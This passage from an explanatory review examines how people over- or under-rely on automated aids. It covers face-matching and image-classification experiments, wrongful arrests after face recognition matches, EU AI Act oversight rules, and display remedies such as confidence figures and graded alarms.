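| 97.6% | Its accuracy and a similarity score for each pair | 76% | 87% | 84–89% |
| 92.9% | Its accuracy | 77% | 84% | 77–91% |
| 92.9% | That it was right on "most" trials | 74% | 81% | 74–88% |

All four groups improved with the aid, but all four undermatched it and ended up less accurate than the aid alone. In the first group, the aid made two mistakes in 84 pairs, so a person who copied every answer would have got 82 right. Participants averaged about 70, which means that they rejected correct advice at least about 12 times on average, even if they accepted both of the aid's mistakes. Bartlett and McCarley had also found undermatching with coloured dots, and the online workers who consulted GPT-4o in the experiment by Kong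 and colleagues also deferred to it too rarely.

Correct advice improved accuracy most on the pairs that people found hardest. The link between difficulty and improvement was much stronger than in a control group without the aid. People may have deferred to the aid more when they were unsure, although hard pairs also leave more room for improvement.

Carragher and Hancock expected an aid that was right only 54.8% of the time to harm accuracy, but it had no measurable effect, even for people who knew only that it would be right on most trials. Copying the aid on a random one in seven pairs would have lowered their accuracy by about three points, roughly the largest drop compatible with the data, so they are unlikely to have copied it indiscriminately much more often than that. But they could have copied it much more often on pairs where they would otherwise have guessed, without lowering their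 accuracy. That is probably what happened with the 50% machine on hard pairs.

The aids in these experiments were less accurate than the real system behind them, which got all 168 pairs right. The researchers had to add mistakes to have any to study. People can overmatch an aid that is 97.6% accurate by at most 2.4 percentage points, because agreement can't exceed 100%. As aids improve, overmatching therefore becomes a problem mainly on the kinds of case where they are still unreliable.

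Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used real mistakes made by FaceNet, a face recognition model that was right on about 93% of their pairs. In the first of three experiments, 94 people generally did better with FaceNet's answers than without. But the average participant did not beat FaceNet alone in any of the three experiments.

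In the first experiment, 30 of the 94 people scored higher than FaceNet without any help, so these faces were fairly easy to match. With FaceNet's help, between 30 and 40 people scored higher than it did, depending on how accurate they believed it was.

The experiment was designed to test the effect of that belief. For different blocks of pairs, the screen gave the AI's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown, although it was always about 93%. Like Spain's "expert" and "novice" descriptions, the label changed only the aid's reputation. With the 70% label, people tended to reject more correct answers and accept fewer wrong ones than with the 95% label. Neither difference was significant in a direct comparison, and only 14 pairs had wrong advice. If the effect is real, understating a good aid's accuracy makes people undermatch it more, and they lose more by rejecting correct answers than they gain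 by rejecting the few wrong ones.

Kokje and colleagues also cite earlier face matching research in which people more inclined to trust automation gained more from an AI aid, as one would expect when the aid is better than the person. In that research, the people who did as well as the aid or better had also outperformed the others when working without it.

### Mistakes that people could have caught

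People who reject much of an aid's correct advice may still accept its mistakes, including obvious ones. In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock compared two aids that were both right 90.5% of the time. One made its eight mistakes on the hardest pairs, and the other made its eight on pairs that about 90% or more of people had judged correctly without help. A participant who rejected only those eight obvious mistakes would have got every pair right, so the researchers expected people using the second aid to be more accurate than the aid itself.

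Participants got 83% right both with the aid that made obvious mistakes and with the other aid. Wrong advice on an easy pair made people less accurate on that pair than they had been without advice, though wrong advice on hard pairs reduced accuracy more. With the aid that made obvious mistakes, participants gave about 14 wrong answers. At most eight of these can have come from accepting the aid's mistakes, so at least six came from rejecting correct advice.

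People could make both kinds of error without it showing in the agreement rate. This group's rate was between 73% and 92%, so it could even have equalled the aid's accuracy.

Participants in the experiments by Kokje and colleagues were also much less accurate when the AI's advice was wrong than when it was correct, by about 19 points in the first experiment and about 29 in the third. The researchers call this substantial overreliance, but the advice may not explain the whole gap, because faces that confuse the software can also confuse people. Carragher and Hancock found that the pairs on which the real system was less certain also tended to be harder for people, especially when both photographs showed the same person. Carragher and Hancock's own comparison avoids this problem because different participants saw the same pairs with correct advice, wrong advice or none.

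A good start can make people slower to notice that an aid has become bad. In one condition of Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' experiment, the machine was right on 95% of the first ten normal pairs, 50% of the next ten and 5% of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 71% before advice to 67% after it, unless a notice announced each change of machine. The loss was about one pair in 30 among 20 people, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Kokje and colleagues describe a similar result from Fysh and Bindemann (2018). In that study, participants who had first had a round of feedback in which all the advice was correct then relied on the advice more and made more errors when it was wrong.

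### Noisy pictures of everyday objects

The experiment most like Spain's in its use of image noise produced the most encouraging result. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people in 2022 to sort 256 pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The pictures had eight levels of noise, from none to severe. An AI classifier helped with 192 of them. Depending on the participant, the classifier was less accurate than people usually are at this task, about as accurate, or more accurate.

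People were more accurate with each of the three classifiers than without, even the one that was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy came close to a benchmark that counts an answer as right if either the person alone or the AI alone would have got it right. Nobody could reach that benchmark by agreeing with the AI at a fixed rate, because they would have to know whether to trust their own answer or the AI's on each picture.

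Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that their participants showed no automation bias. Their test was lenient because it compared participants with someone who copies the AI every time, so a person could overmatch an aid by a wide margin and still pass. The participants' near-optimal accuracy is much stronger evidence, at least with the weakest classifier, which they clearly outperformed. With the two better classifiers, their accuracy was closer to the AI's.

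The researchers give three reasons why people did so well. Participants were familiar with everyday objects and knew how well they could recognise them, they had to state their confidence in each answer, and they saw the correct answer after every picture. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Spain's students also received it.

Another difference may be that the picture stayed on the screen beside the AI's suggestions. Someone who saw only noise could look again after the AI suggested "bear" and check for something like an ear or a snout. Spain's students saw the message only after the image had gone. The classifier also shaded each category by its estimated probability, so when it was uncertain, it highlighted several options faintly. People could therefore see which suggestions were weak, even if they couldn't judge the picture.

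### Cadets and passport officers

Nearly all the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers. Kahn and colleagues' comparison of West Point cadets with the public is more relevant to Spain's imaginary analyst. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile, and the advice they received was right about half the time.

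When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and members of the public 18% of the time. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the groups may have differed in their experience of AI in ways the adjustment doesn't account for.

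Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of all the easier rounds with AI advice and followed wrong advice in 4%. For the public, the figures were 45% and 9%. This probably isn't strong evidence of undermatching, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as rejecting correct advice if they didn't switch, and they seem to have included people who had agreed with the advice from the start.

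The cadets had about 258 easier rounds with correct AI advice, and the researchers count 229 rejections of that advice. But the cadets had got 77% of their practice rounds right. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, the correct advice contradicted them only about 60 times, so in most of the 229 "rejections" they must already have had the right answer. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because they include only people who changed their minds.

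The experiment also varied the adviser's reputation. Some participants read that the adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested and trained, and others that it was still being tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young, university-educated members of the public. Military training evidently doesn't stop people from responding to a good reputation. The reputation here had no connection with accuracy, but the cadets couldn't have known that, and it is normally sensible to consider an aid's test record.

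The figures on wrong advice leave out the harder rounds, in which the researchers hid one of the three features and nobody could check the advice. Those rounds are the closest equivalent to Spain's poor images. The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may therefore depend on seeing enough to check it.

Experience with both the task and the software doesn't guarantee good results either. Carragher and Hancock describe an experiment by White and colleagues (2015) in which a face recognition system searched millions of photographs and returned the eight faces most like a target face. Participants had to pick the right person or decide that none of the eight matched. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work were wrong on more than half the trials, and so were students. The software was much weaker than today's, but choosing among similar faces hasn't become any easier for people.

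### One habit, two kinds of error

The conflicting results don't require two kinds of people, one too trusting and the other too sceptical. Suppose someone working alone is right in 90% of clear cases and can only guess in unclear ones. When an aid disagrees, this person gives way 10% of the time in clear cases and half the time in unclear ones. They do this with every aid, because they don't know how accurate it is. If there are two possible answers and the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's, the habit produces these results:

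| Cases | Aid's accuracy | Agreement rate | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| Unclear | 95% | 75% | 50% | 73% |
| Clear | 30% | 41% | 90% | 84% |
| Unclear | 30% | 75% | 50% | 40% |

The same habit leads a person to undermatch the good aid and overmatch the bad one. In unclear cases, the person agrees with both aids equally often, much as participants did with the 95% and 5% machines on hard pairs. Both errors also lower accuracy more in these cases. Copying the good aid would have raised accuracy from 73% to 95%, and ignoring the bad one would have kept it at 50% instead of letting it fall to 40%.

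Whether an experiment finds overmatching depends a great deal on how accurate its aid is. Carragher and Hancock, and Kokje and colleagues, mostly tested aids that were right more than 90% of the time, which left little room for overmatching. Two earlier face matching experiments used invented systems that were right on only 50% or 60% of trials. The researchers concluded that people were biased towards accepting the machine's decisions.

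A single aid can produce both errors if it is much less accurate in unclear cases. The person in the example would overmatch any aid that was right in fewer than 75% of those cases. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, this overmatching does harm only when the aid is right less than half the time. Few aids are likely to be that inaccurate across all unclear cases, but an aid could be that inaccurate on a particular kind, such as photographs of the same person taken decades apart.

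## What harm can overmatching do in practice?

Organisations often have a person review an automated aid's output before a decision is made, to catch the aid's mistakes. This review adds safety only when the person notices that the aid is wrong. If poor images lead the person to agree with nearly everything, the two together make almost all the errors the aid would make alone, even though every decision has a human approval on file.

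### How much does a human check catch?

Suppose an aid flags 1,000 poor images, 250 of the flags are wrong, and an operator accepts or rejects each one. When Spain and Bliss gave students an expert aid and poor images, the students rejected only about 13% of the false messages at 75% confidence. The table compares that rate with two better ones. The last two columns assume the operator is guessing and so rejects the same share of correct flags as of wrong ones.

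| Wrong flags rejected | Wrong flags still accepted | Correct flags lost by guessing | Total errors when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 217 | 98 | 315 |
| 50% | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| 90% | 25 | 675 | 700 |

Without a human check, there would be 250 errors. An operator who accepts all the correct flags makes fewer errors than that in every row, but rejecting flags by guesswork only adds errors. Telling operators to be more sceptical therefore doesn't help if they can't tell which flags to doubt.

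The students were close to guessing. Their overall rate of "target" answers implies that they also rejected about 16% of the correct messages. At these rates, operators checking the 1,000 flags would accept about 217 wrong ones and reject 120 correct ones, nearly 90 more errors than the aid would make alone.

Approval by such a reviewer doesn't make a flag more likely to be right. The probability is 75% before the review and about 74% after approval. If a reviewer instead rejects 90% of the wrong flags and accepts every correct one, an approved flag is right 97% of the time. But both reviewers leave the same entry in the file, so a supervisor or judge who reads the file later may count the flag and the approval as two pieces of evidence when there is only one.

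### A blurred still in Detroit

In well-documented cases, police have accepted mistakes made by face recognition software. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, and the software searches a database for the most similar faces. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after such a search and held him for about 30 hours. The fullest account of his side is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) against the city, filed by his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation.

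In October 2018 a thief took five watches from a Detroit shop. The security camera filmed from above and at a distance, and a baseball cap shaded the thief's face. The city's police chief later called the image blurry. Five months after the theft, a detective sent a still to the Michigan State Police for a face recognition search, and they sent back Williams's name. The software had matched the still to his expired driving licence photograph but had not returned his newer one as a likely match. The police report gave no similarity score and listed no other candidates. It carried a prominent warning that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

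A second detective then put Williams's current licence photograph in a six-photograph line-up and showed the line-up to a security consultant who had only watched the same video. Nobody who had been in the shop took part, although a salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. The consultant already knew that face recognition had produced a match, and she picked Williams while comparing the photographs with a still from the video.

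A sergeant from the timekeeping office, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the request for a warrant. According to the complaint, neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video, and the request omitted the fact that the consultant hadn't witnessed the theft. Five people, including the detective and the consultant, had now accepted the match, but none had added evidence from outside the video and the search. Nobody had checked where Williams was during the theft, when he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

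The software may also have been less reliable for someone like Williams, who is Black. The complaint cites tests by the US standards agency NIST in which false match rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces, and differed by a factor of 100 between some countries. Those tests used good photographs, so they don't measure how often a still like this one would produce a false match.

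Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The city did not admit liability, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024).

### A "93% match" in Florida

Robert Dillon's case is closer to Spain's experiment, because the officer received a percentage along with a match from a poor picture. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. Dillon's lawsuit is still in progress, and no court has yet tested the claims in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The complaint alleges that the probe image was an officer's phone photograph of a computer screen showing the security footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned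 away from the camera. A sheriff's sergeant ran the search and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match on facial features".

The 93% figure was a similarity score, which measures how alike the software finds two faces, not the probability that they belong to the same person. If the offender isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, however high the score. A large database is also likely to contain lookalikes. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) names a Florida system as the source of the match, and that system held more than 38 million images in 2022. Spain's students could take "75%" literally because three in four of those messages were right. An officer who takes "93%" literally will believe the odds are 13 to 1 in favour of a match, which the score doesn't support.

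The officer in charge did make some checks. He phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. He also requested a search of number-plate cameras, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county during the three days around the incident. The restaurant's manager had told him that the man was a regular customer, which seems unlikely for someone who lives 300 miles away. The complaint alleges that the officer left all of this out of the warrant application. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The sheriff's office told WUSF that it could not comment on a pending lawsuit.

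Apart from the match, the evidence against Dillon was a photo line-up in which the manager picked him and wrote that she was 100% sure. Her choice was not independent support for the match, for a reason given in the complaint. The software had picked Dillon because he looked like the offender, and the police had picked the other five men because they looked like Dillon. So of the six, Dillon probably looked most like the man she remembered, even though he was innocent.

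Suppose, for example, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the offender than the other five men in the lineup do, a witness who always chooses someone will pick him one time in six. Being picked therefore multiplies the odds that a suspect is guilty by almost five. But if the innocent suspect looks so much like the offender that the witness would pick him 60% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

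In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests counted in the complaint, a witness picked the lookalike the software had found from a line-up. Detroit's settlement with Williams now bars line-ups based only on a face recognition match, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*.

People who compare the photographs directly can also repeat the software's error. Software suggested Kimberlee Williams, an innocent Oklahoma woman, as the suspect in a bank fraud in Maryland. A bank investigator compared her arrest photographs with stills from the bank's camera and decided that she was the person in the stills, according to a memo that the ACLU (2026) quotes in a letter about the case.

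### Matches that the officers could have rejected

People also accept wrong matches when the image is good. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque in Florence, Kentucky, and the bank's camera got an unobstructed view of his face. A detective ran a still through face recognition software and swore that the suspect matched a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, published by the legal news site Diario Judicial, reports that, judging by the pictures in the court file, the two had little in common except that both were Black men with facial hair. Osorio had been at work in Nebraska that day. He spent about two weeks in jail in January 2025.

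The detective had more to go on than the image. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the US constitution forbids arrests that rest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

In Reno, Nevada, an officer had even better evidence against a match. A casino's face recognition system mistook Jason Killinger for a man the casino had banned, and the officer arrested him in 2023 although he was carrying several identity documents in his own name. The officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the motor vehicles department, but later testified that the arrest should never have happened. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that, according to court filings,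 the software had such a good reputation that Reno police would ask the casino to help identify suspects.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home. According to the lawsuit she filed in September 2026, police had run the photograph on a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a commercial face recognition service. A Fargo detective sought a warrant based on the match. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it. Fargo's police and city government have since acknowledged errors in the investigation.

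### Do these cases prove that police overmatch?

None of these cases shows overmatching, because each involves a single decision to accept a wrong output, and one decision isn't enough to calculate an agreement rate. Even a police force that undermatches can make some wrongful arrests. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in the report on Lipps, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests that followed a face recognition match. To tell whether police overmatch, researchers would also need to know how many matches the police received, how many were right and how many they acted on. Lawsuits can't provide these numbers, because nobody sues over a wrong match that the police rejected or a right one that they ignored.

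The Williams complaint contains one rough estimate of accuracy. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time of the arrest, said that face recognition used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time. If he was right, about 4% of matches were correct, and a force that made arrests on one match in ten would be overmatching. But Craig was giving an impression, and it is unknown how often Detroit's officers acted on a match.

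### When rejecting the aid does more harm

Operators also cause errors when they override a good aid, and these can be worse. Suppose the 1,000 flags mark possible tumours on scans, and 250 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 90% of the wrong flags but also 10% of the 750 correct ones, which leaves 25 false alarms and 75 missed tumours. The reviewer makes 100 errors compared with the aid's 250, and agrees with the aid 70% of the time, five points below its accuracy.

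However, in avoiding 225 false alarms, the reviewer has missed 75 tumours. If a missed tumour is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, accepting every flag does less harm, even though it is the most a reviewer can overmatch. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad, the careful reviewer's errors do as much harm as 775 false alarms, compared with 250 for someone who accepts everything.

Police can also investigate a match before deciding whether to arrest anyone. Even if only one match in 25 is right, spending an hour finding out where the person was at the time of the crime may be worthwhile. An arrest needs much stronger evidence. If arresting an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to arrest a guilty one, the probability of guilt should be above 91% before police make an arrest. Agreeing with nearly every match is therefore fairly harmless if it leads only to an investigation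 in which officers gather other evidence and take it seriously.

### What does EU law ask of the human check?

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in policing and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must also meet competence and training requirements, which survived the amendments of July 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

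Awareness of automation bias could help someone who has good evidence but doesn't use it, as seems to have happened in Kentucky, but it helps much less when an operator can see nothing in the image.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Police searches like those in Detroit and Florida could therefore be exempt even in Europe.

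These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as biometrics and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate provision covers systems that public authorities use.

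How much a second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each, working alone, would accept half of the 250 wrong flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only about 63, so the second person halves the number that get through. If they make the same mistakes, both will accept the same 125 and the second person will catch none. Two people looking at the same blurred image probably share many mistakes, because neither can see the missing detail.

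Requiring two approvals also loses more correct flags. If each person accepts 90% of the 750 correct ones and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will reject about 143, compared with 75 for one person alone. The extra losses may be acceptable before an arrest but serious when the flags mark tumours.

Article 14's requirement that people check a match "separately" addresses one source of shared mistakes, since a person who doesn't know a colleague's answer can't copy it. The consultant in Detroit knew that the police already had a match. But even if she hadn't known, she would still have been comparing a shaded face with a man the software had picked because he resembled it. The evidence from Williams's drive home and the search for Dillon's number plates did not depend on the pictures, and both pointed to the right answer.

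## What keeps agreement in line with accuracy?

In the Williams and Dillon cases, evidence from outside the image pointed to the mistakes, but an analyst or baggage screener may have only the image and the aid's message. Most of the remedies below therefore change what the aid displays. A good remedy reduces one kind of error, accepting wrong outputs or rejecting correct ones, by more than it increases the other. If operators simply agree less often, their agreement rate can fall to the aid's accuracy even as they make more errors than before.

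### Showing confidence case by case

An overall accuracy figure averages over easy and hard cases. A confidence figure for each case could help operators decide which outputs to doubt.

In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall accuracy, which was 70% according to Spain's review of the experiment. The other half saw a continually updated confidence level of 89, 50 or 25%. The pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. Spain adds that pilots who knew only the fixed figure tended to comply with the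 aid too often.

The display may have worked so well because the low-confidence advice was usually wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) points out that this advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots gained by rejecting it. Some said they always rejected it, although this meant also rejecting the quarter that was correct.

The 2024 paper's own experiment was less encouraging. In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a confidence rating with the advice, either "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). They were no more accurate overall than the other students. When the rating was "somewhat confident", they rejected more of the aid's wrong advice but also more of its correct advice,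 and they took longer to decide.

A difference in accuracy between 90% and 60% gives an operator less guidance than one between 89% and 25%. An operator with no other evidence should reject advice that is right 25% of the time but still follow advice that is right 60% of the time. A "somewhat confident" message helps only if it prompts a check that finds the aid's errors. The students slowed down, but they didn't get better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

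Showing the aid's reasoning worked better. For half the missions, the screen showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. Students then accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, so their overall agreement rate rose. Someone looking only at that rate might have mistaken the improvement for a move towards overmatching.

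Confidence figures can also do harm if they don't reflect how often the aid is right. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to classify noisy pictures of everyday objects with help from one of three AI classifiers. About half of them saw the possible answers shaded according to the classifier's confidence, while the others saw only its top choice.

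The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would be right 70% of the time without the display would be right about 73% of the time with the best classifier's display and 64% with the worst's. The display also made people switch their answers more often with the worst classifier and less often with the best.

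Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's confidence misled people, because it matched the classifier's actual accuracy least well. That classifier was also the only one of the three without extra training on noisy images. An aid's confidence may therefore be least dependable on poor images, where operators have the least evidence of their own. The experiment can't settle whether the classifier's confidence misled people, because the worst classifier was both less accurate and worse at estimating its accuracy. The statistical analysis also doesn't seem to account for each person giving 192 answers. If so, the effects are less certain than they look.

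### Did confidence figures cause Spain's false alarms?

Spain treats the rise in false alarms with stated confidence as a cost of displaying it. However, the smaller study by Spain and Bliss suggests that the figures changed where false alarms occurred more than how many there were. These are the false alarm rates in that study:

| Message | Target-free images (of each quality) | Clear images | Poor images |
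|---|---|---|---|
| 25% confident | 18 | 26% | 41% |
| 50% confident | 12 | 40% | 58% |
| 75% confident | 6 | 63% | 81% |
| No message | 12 | 36% | 57% |

On poor images, these rates amount to about 19 false alarms over the 36 target-free images that came with a message. At the students' false-alarm rate without a message, there would have been about 21. On clear images, the total is about 13 at either rate.

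A confidence figure should produce this shift when misses and false alarms are equally bad. If false alarms are much worse, the high rate at 75% confidence is a serious problem, but removing the figure wouldn't solve it. Operators would need to know how strong the evidence must be before they act.

### "75% confident no target"

Spain suggests that an aid should state its confidence only in the more likely answer. The aid would report that it is "75% confident" that there is no target, rather than "25% confident" that there is one. Both messages contain the same information, but the first should be harder to mistake for a sign that the aid is performing badly.

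Spain didn't test this wording and cautions that people are bad at interpreting negative statements. An aid could avoid the negative by displaying "probably clear, 75%". It would also need a separate message for 50% confidence, when neither answer is more likely. "Cannot tell" would be more accurate there than a warning that a target could be present.

The new wording would also make the agreement rate easier to interpret. Spain's students answered "target" to 36% of the 25% messages on average, which Spain counts as over-complying. If they gave the same answers to a "no target" message that was right 75% of the time, they would agree with it 64% of the time, undermatching it by 11 percentage points.

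### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows how likely an emergency is. An ordinary binary alarm has one threshold, which designers often set low to catch nearly every emergency, so most of its alarms can be false. Wiczorek and Manzey write in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that operators commonly either ignore these alarms, which is dangerous, or check all of them, which takes time from other work. A graded alarm adds a second, higher threshold to separate likely emergencies from unlikely ones.

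Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a graded alarm display in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while monitoring four numbers for a signal, and an automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The display could improve how participants divided their attention between the tasks without necessarily demanding more of it.

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, measured the effect on individual alarms. Thirty students worked on simulated flight tasks while alarms warned of possible engine trouble. Each half-hour session had 100 alarms, 18 of them true. The binary system used the same signal for all 100. The graded system divided them into 16 "danger" alarms, 14 of them true, and 84 "warning" alarms, 4 of them true. To respond to an alarm, students had to leave their main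 tasks and look up the engine readings.

| | Binary alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms answered | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms answered | 54% | 27% |
| All alarms answered | 54% | 37% |

The students answered more of the true alarms and half as many of the false ones, so they became better at choosing which alarms to answer.

Students using the binary system answered 54% of alarms when only 18% were true. Answering an alarm only meant checking it, and the points system rewarded checking, so the gap of 36 percentage points is not necessarily overmatching. Students earned three points for checking a true alarm and fixing the problem, and lost three for ignoring it. They earned one point for ignoring a false alarm and scored zero if they checked it and then cancelled. With these scores, checking earns more points on average than ignoring whenever more than one alarm in seven is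 true.

For the engine task alone, the students should therefore have checked every binary alarm, and they overmatched too little. With the graded system, the best policy was to check only the "danger" alarms. If the students always read the engine status correctly, their response rates imply about 44 points per session with the binary alarm and 92 with the graded one. The best policies would have earned 54 and 110.

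Operators can miss real problems even when they use graded alarms well. Four of the 18 real problems triggered only a "warning", so someone who followed the best policy would have missed all four. That may be acceptable when each miss loses three points, but not when a miss could destroy an engine.

*Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) supports the main result with a later experiment, in which 40 students did similar flight tasks. Graded alarms improved the students' decisions about which alarms to answer, especially when engine faults were rare, but did not change how ready they were to respond in general.

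In all these experiments, people had other tasks to do at the same time. Participants in the 2024 vehicle experiment did not, and the paper suggests this as one reason why confidence information didn't help them. Someone with time to examine every case has less need for a signal showing which ones deserve attention.

### Do four levels help baggage screeners?

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, suggest that extra alarm levels may not help, because users may simplify the task by responding to two levels in the same way. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a four-level alarm with a binary one at a simulated subway checkpoint where 30% of bags contained a forbidden item such as a knife or gun.

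The binary alarm displayed "danger" or "safe". The four-level alarm added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases. Each participant used both, with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time overall. The share of correct messages varied much more than these figures suggest, as a calculation from Zhou's settings shows:

| Aid's overall accuracy | "Danger", binary | "Danger", four-level | "Warning" | "Possible safe" | "Safe", four-level |
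|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 69% | 41% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 63% | 77% | 44% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 79% | 89% | 43% | 78% | 98% |

Even with the best aid, fewer than half the "warning" messages were right. A screener who believed the aid was 90% accurate and accepted 90% of its warnings would overmatch them by 47 percentage points. A warning is therefore a good reason to look at the bag again, but not enough to conclude that it contains a weapon.

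Zhou found no significant difference in how well people detected forbidden items with a binary alarm and a four-level alarm when the aid was 70% or 80% accurate. At 90% accuracy, people did better with the binary alarm. Their average sensitivity (d') was about 2.8 with the binary alarm and 1.87 with the four-level alarm, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone.

But only six people were tested at each accuracy level, so the result at 90% could easily reflect a few individuals. The intermediate messages are also unlikely to explain the whole drop. With the 90% aid, only about 16 of every 100 bags came with an intermediate message. Someone who guessed on those 16 and copied the aid on the other 84 would have had a d' of about 2.4. To fall to 1.87, people must have made errors on other bags too, or done considerably worse than guessing on those 16.

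Zhou also tried an "automated decision" mode, which hid every bag the aid judged safe and left screeners to recheck only those marked "danger". Screeners therefore had to accept every "safe" judgment. In 100 bags, 30 of which contain a forbidden item, the aid would hide about nine of those items at 70% accuracy, six at 80% and three at 90%. Participants rated this mode highest at 90% accuracy, though most of the differences in ratings could be due to chance. Zhou did not compare detection in this mode with detection in the other two, so the ratings are no evidence that it was safer.

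### Experience with the aid

Operators can also learn an aid's accuracy by watching it work. Spain recommends training that gives operators immediate feedback on the aid's answers and their own, and teaches them which situations make the aid unreliable. Spain's experiment didn't test this training, though it did give feedback after every answer. The false alarm rate fell from 52% to 48% and then 45% over its three sessions, but this isn't clear evidence of better judgment, because by the last session students were also agreeing too rarely with the 75% messages on clear images.

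A short demonstration can easily mislead operators. If an aid is right 95% of the time, about 36% of operators who each watched 20 cases would see no mistakes. Twenty cases are also too few to estimate a weaker aid's accuracy well. An aid that is right 60% of the time has about a one in eight chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 right, and 15 is the expected score for an aid that is right 75% of the time.

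The demonstration also has to include the kinds of image that operators will see. They can't learn from twenty clear images how accurate the aid is on poor ones. Fysh and Bindemann found in face matching that people who first see only correct advice may accept more of the wrong advice that follows.

### A notice that the aid has changed

A software update can make an operator's past experience with an aid misleading. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues tested a simple remedy in their face matching experiment. They told some participants at the start that there were three AIs, and each time the AI changed, they showed a message saying which one the participant was about to use. The message did not say whether the new AI was better or worse.

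The notice seemed to help with the machine that started well and then got worse. On normal pairs, the advice lowered accuracy by one percentage point for participants with the notice and by four points for those without it. Participants with the notice moved their answers towards the machine's suggestion in 11% of cases, compared with 22% for those without it.

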